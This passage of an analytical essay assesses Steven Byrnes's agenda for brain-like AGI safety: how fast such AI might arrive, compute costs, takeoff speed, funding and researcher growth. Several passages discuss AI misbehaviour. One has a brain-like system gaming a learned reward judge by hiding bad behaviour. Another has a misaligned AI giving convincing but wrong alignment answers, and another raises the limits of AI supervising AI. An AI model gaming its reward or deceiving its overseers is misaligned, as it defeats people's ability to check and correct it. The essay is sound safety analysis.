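4. The developers will then need a reward function that makes the system care about people, and they will have to rely on whatever research already exists.

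If he is right about all four, the few people now working on the agenda may have to produce most of that research before anyone else sees the need for it.

### Whether language models will stall

Byrnes points out that people have founded companies, invented science and gone to the Moon without a smarter being repeatedly assigning them the next task. He thinks language models will never manage such projects alone, because imitating human text makes them useful quickly but offers no clear way to go far beyond existing human knowledge. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but he says a language model trained on text without any grammar would not.

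Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a mind has to come up with ideas, select the ones that work and keep building on them to go far beyond what others know. People do this by permanently changing what they know. A language model can build on its discoveries only within the limited amount of text it can process at once, unless its developers train it again.

Byrnes withholds some of his other reasons. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he explains that if his ideas about the limits of language models are right, publishing them could help somebody build AGI sooner. This is a responsible choice, but it means outsiders can't check part of the case for his central premise.

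In June 2026, he added a note to that post regretting the word "plateau". Chess programs get better with every version but will never take over the world, and he now says that language models may likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. A month later, in the comments on *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he described the missing ability as a kind of "figuring things out" that people do, especially over long periods. He was confident that language models would never wipe out humanity, advance science by centuries and colonise the galaxy, but found more ordinary predictions tricky. The revised view is harder to refute than the prediction of a plateau, because almost any new achievement could count as one of the things language models are good at.

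Even so, events in the following months weakened it. *Foom & Doom 1* uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) describes a result from the month before, OpenAI's computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Proving this is half of another prize problem.

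Byrnes had already answered a similar objection in July. He said that mathematicians could understand the then-current AI results using concepts they already had, much as one learns a stranger's name. He contrasted this with the 200 years of ideas behind today's number theory, and with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human thinking about chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. The Yang–Mills proof partly fits his account. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. But most human proofs also rest on earlier work, and hardly any mathematician could meet a standard of 200 years of new theory.

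Language models also began to improve faster at pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* had described very little progress in scaling up this stage since GPT-4. In November 2026, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This acceleration counts against sceptics who expected language models to stall for lack of data or computing power. It does not directly contradict Byrnes, because a model that predicts text better is a better imitator.

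AI models are still weak at long, open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported the results that November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

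But this gap is closing quickly too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Forecasters disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. In early 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved sharply toward earlier dates in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast debate from the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil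 gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the next kind of AI would take "probably 5 to 25 years".

Evidence from late 2026 makes it more likely that language models will reach AGI first. Anyone who shared Byrnes's 2025 view that brain-like AGI was much more likely than not should probably be less confident now. But even a small or moderate chance of brain-like AGI would still be worth preparing for, and if Byrnes is right about what language models lack, a replacement for them might not take long to arrive.

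Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this last point by listing the steps that led to current models, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. Whether AGI is far away depends on how many of these steps its inventors would have to replace. One reader took from the essay that AI companies are content to scale up for now, but would all turn to research at once if scaling stopped working. If so, a stall in language models could bring brain-like AGI closer.

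### Whether a small team could build it

The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, and the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in a small genome. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none has produced software that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful method exists that nobody has found.

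Byrnes expects training a human-level system from scratch to take about a thousandth of the computing used to train the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, can together perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second at best, and at that rate they would finish in 23 days. Byrnes similarly expects a training run to take a couple of weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford this once they knew the method, so governments that monitored only giant data centres would miss most of them.

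He argued in 2023 that a pause on very large training runs might even make things worse, because researchers who could not use more computing power would put more effort into better algorithms. In his view, better algorithms are what is still needed to get from today's AI to AGI.

The longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1* comes from a commenter who expects slower progress. The commenter accepts that a very different method might exist but says its first versions would be inefficient, and imagines one that needs 1,000 times more computing than a human brain uses in a lifetime. If Byrnes's figure is about right for an efficient version, this early version would need roughly as much computing as GPT-4 did. A large AI company could easily supply that much, but it is far beyond a hobbyist's means.

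The commenter's order of events seems more likely, since engineers usually get something to work before they make it cheap. It would also leave fewer developers for safety researchers to find and persuade. But a project that needs expensive chips doesn't necessarily need many people. Astera's laboratory has plenty of money and is aiming for only about 30 researchers.

### How fast the last stretch would be

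Byrnes estimates that after the new method first does something that looks like a step towards AGI, developers will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years, by his reading. In calendar time, he expects the gap to last between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week.

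In his view, most of the difficult work comes before the system does anything impressive. A language model can repeat human knowledge long before it can add to it. A brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding, as AlphaZero did, and until it had, language models would do everything better. By the time it overtook them, its developers would have solved almost every problem in building superintelligence. They could then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, and let copies share what they had learned. If the developers got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers about the brain.

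The public might see very little of brain-like AGI before it is superintelligent. Byrnes thinks it most likely that nobody will deploy such a system before then. Developers of a cheap system are under little pressure to earn money early, and an engineer could spend a month improving it instead of preparing it for release.

The commenter finds this unconvincing. The core ideas behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but developing them into today's systems took many years. Chess and Go programs also took many years to go from ordinary human play to beating champions. The commenter estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. Developers could also combine an early brain-like learner with a language model, so that its abilities would rise more gradually.

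Byrnes argues in his post that a slow transition requires some bottleneck that allows impressive results but holds back superintelligence, and he can't see what it would be. The commenter suggests that one possible bottleneck is the time needed to make a wasteful algorithm efficient, which could be years, during which its users would need more chips than they could easily buy. This is a reasonable answer, and it makes two years look like a low estimate. But neither can point to an example, because nobody has built a general learner of this kind.

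Preparation matters even if the transition to brain-like AGI takes three or four years rather than a week. Byrnes spent about five years getting to a first sketch of human social instincts, so someone starting from nothing could run out of time.

### How safety research would reach the developers

Byrnes imagines the developers' source code with an empty space labelled "reward function". He hopes some of them will look for published research before their usual trial and error stops working, and that they will find clear explanations and workable ideas.

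The code needed to give a brain-like AGI compassion and respect for norms may be short. *Foom & Doom 2* estimates that the human genome builds in these traits with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. If someone had already written and tested those lines, another developer might be able to adapt them within days.

Before that, the developers might notice the danger too late, never hear of the research, or not believe it. Byrnes's experience with Yann LeCun is discouraging. When LeCun published his plan for machine intelligence in 2022, Byrnes wrote a response saying that the plan left alignment unsolved. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum three years later, Byrnes said he had received no answer, though he was pretty sure LeCun knew of the response.

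In 2025, he turned his series into a 200-page PDF, partly because people told him they couldn't or wouldn't cite blog posts. But a developer in a hurry would probably be more interested in a reward function they could run on their own system than in any essay. A funder who wanted the research to reach developers would therefore need to support both theorists and people who write and test code.

### Whether language-model alignment would carry over

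Critics of the agenda can point out that hundreds of people already work on aligning language models and that some of their methods might transfer to brain-like AGI. For example, developers could train a model to recognise good and bad behaviour, then use its judgements as the brain-like system's rewards instead of writing a reward function by hand.

Byrnes expects this idea to fail. When developers adjust a language model with such a judge, they usually penalise the model for drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. Without this penalty, the model finds nonsense that the judge scores highly, such as the same word over and over. Developers could not limit a brain-like system this way because it would get all its competent behaviour from rewards. It would also be much better at finding ways to get high scores from the judge, including hiding bad behaviour.

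*How hard a problem is alignment* explains that its author became less worried about AI over the past five years, primarily because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. A reader persuaded by this should be more worried about a system that lacks those properties.

The case that safety work on language models would transfer is stronger if the first brain-like AGI is a hybrid that also learns by imitation. The commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks almost any method can be mixed with imitation, and developers would want the early boost in ability. A hybrid might inherit human concepts that researchers already know how to find inside a language model, which would make it easier to attach rewards to them. Tools for testing and monitoring AI might also be useful for both kinds of system. So Byrnes is probably too pessimistic in seeing hardly any overlap. But developers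 would still have to keep the system's motives good as it went on learning, which early imitation would not ensure.

### Whether researchers could switch later

A funder might prefer to wait, because alignment researchers already understand machine learning and many could move to brain-like AGI within months if it began to look real. By then they would know much more about its design and could avoid years of guessing. Until then, they could work on the systems people already use.

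Byrnes and a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the strategy of waiting to prepare until AGI is only as far away as preparation takes. Byrnes called this a terrible model because nobody will know either length of time until it is too late. He guessed that if people waited for an obvious signal to start, such as a new kind of AI that uses language and solves problems that language models can't, only zero to two years would remain. He asked the sceptic what other signal they had in mind.

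Funders could improve the waiting strategy by answering his question now. For instance, they might watch for a system that learns to use language from about as much experience as a child has, and agree in advance how much money to release if one appears. This would save the months they might otherwise spend deciding whether the sign was real. They would also need enough experienced people to teach newcomers, so even a funder who planned to switch later would have a reason to support a small group today.

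### Whether AI could do the missing research

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues against relying on AI systems to do alignment research, though they may be able to by the time brain-like AGI is close, because a misaligned AI would not care about solving the problem and might produce convincing but wrong answers. He also thinks an early brain-like AGI would find it easier to invent superintelligence than to align it, because the developers would already be close to superintelligence, while alignment would still need difficult new ideas.

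Using AI to supervise other AI has a related problem. Suppose a trusted AI checks a few decisions by a more capable AI that has spent six months planning a company. Those decisions depend on everything the more capable AI has learned, so the supervisor can't judge the decisions without learning much of the same material. Byrnes worries that this learning could change the supervisor's motives.

These objections mainly concern brain-like AIs. Language models already exist, and Byrnes is happy for researchers to get help from them, though he expects them to remain mundane tools. The recent proofs suggest he underestimates what they could contribute. One of the eight programmes on his list calls for theorems about what the entries in an AGI's world-model mean. AI mathematicians might help a lot there, once somebody had worked out what to prove. AI could also search thousands of papers for evidence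 against his claims about neuroscience, or test many reward functions on small simulated agents.

The AI would be less useful where nobody can check the answer. A computer can verify a proof, but not that a proposed reward function would keep a superintelligence kind. The weaknesses Epoch AI found, such as relying on first attempts and missing the important result, would be serious in this kind of work. Somebody also has to give the AI these tasks, and almost nobody will spend computing time on brain-like AGI safety if so few people are responsible for it.

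AI researchers might also discover the brain-like method themselves. Byrnes doubts this, but says that if they did, he would still want to prepare for what came afterwards. He dismisses the possibility too quickly, because AI researchers could leave little time for that preparation. Thirty person-years of work would take 1,000 AI researchers about 11 days if each worked at human speed and they could divide the work perfectly. If poor coordination wasted nine-tenths of their effort, the work would still take less than four months.

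The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. If that is right, a brain-like method could follow soon after, even if no human had worked out how the cortex learns. These AI systems could also speed up safety work, but they would make faster progress on a new learning algorithm because they could test it and measure the result.

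### Whether early work could be wasted or harmful

If language models reach AGI, much of the research on social instincts may never be used. Even if the next method is brain-like, researchers may prepare for the wrong version of it. These possibilities justify keeping most of the field on other work, but they are weak reasons to leave this subject so small. Five researchers at $300,000 each would cost 0.15% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

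A more serious objection is that the research could speed up dangerous AI, and Byrnes withholds some of his own ideas for this reason. Work on reward functions could have this effect, because an agent with better curiosity might learn faster, and developers might build a brain-like AGI sooner if they thought somebody had made it safe. A published reward function that worked in small tests but failed in a superintelligence could do real damage by giving them false confidence.

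Byrnes also warns that many people developing alternatives to language models sincerely describe their work as safety research, saying it will make AI more controllable, robust or easier to interpret. Funders who wanted to prepare for brain-like AGI could therefore end up paying to build it. To reduce this risk, they could ask whether a project would help even if it taught nobody how the cortex learns. A study of the cells behind parenting in mice would easily pass this test, but a more efficient model of the cortex would not. Funders could also have someone review sensitive results before publication.

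### Six months' warning or five years'

A simple example shows how much the length of the warning matters. Suppose five people, the top of the range in the 2025 survey, are working full time on the agenda when an obvious sign of brain-like AGI appears. Money is no longer a problem. Each newcomer needs a year of training, during which they produce no useful research and take up 20% of one experienced researcher's time. After that, they are as productive as anyone else and can train others.

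The table shows the total researcher-years available before superintelligence arrives. With slow recruitment, the group takes on one newcomer a year for every five trained researchers, which matches the field's overall growth of about 20% a year. With fast recruitment, every trained researcher takes on one newcomer a year, so the group doubles each year.

| Recruitment | Six months' warning | Five years' warning |
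|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 25 |
| Slow | 2.4 | 36 |
| Fast | 2.0 | 124 |

In the fast case, the group has 5 trained researchers in the first year, then 10, 20, 40 and 80. That adds up to 155 researcher-years over five years, of which a fifth goes to teaching and the remaining 124 to research. With six months' warning, the group would get only 2 researcher-years of research, so a warning ten times as long gives 62 times as much. Recruiting slightly reduces the research done in six months, because the teachers lose time and the newcomers don't finish training.

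Starting early makes a large difference if the warning is short. If the group began growing slowly five years before the sign appeared, it would have about 12 people by then and would have done 36 researcher-years of work. Even if it then stopped training people and had only six months left, it would reach a total of about 42 researcher-years, compared with at most 2.5 for a group that waited for the sign.

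The assumption about training is the most open to challenge. If 100 experienced alignment researchers joined at the start of the six months and needed only three months to become useful, they would provide 25 researcher-years in the remaining three months, as much as the original five researchers could produce in five years. This is the strongest numerical case for switching later, but it depends on finding 100 such people immediately and having enough work for them to do in parallel.

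Some of Byrnes's programmes would suit a large group, which could divide up the literature and check his claims about the brain quickly. Programmers could build a secure test environment in separate pieces, and other teams could each try different reward functions on small agents.

The theory behind a new reward function would be much harder to speed up. Byrnes had to notice that people want to be admired before he could look for a circuit that might explain it, and he needed the circuit before he could ask what it would do in a machine. If the remaining work included two years of steps that had to be done in order, six months would cover a quarter of them, whether 5 people or 500 took part. More people might find a faster approach, but funders couldn't count on that.

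Experiments also take time. Neuroscientists studying how an instinct develops in mice would have to wait for the mice to grow up. Experiments on simulated agents could be faster. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to learn at least 100 times faster than people, so a test equivalent to two years of human experience might take about a week. But testing whether a system had learned to care what people thought of it would require real people to spend time with it and react at their usual speed.
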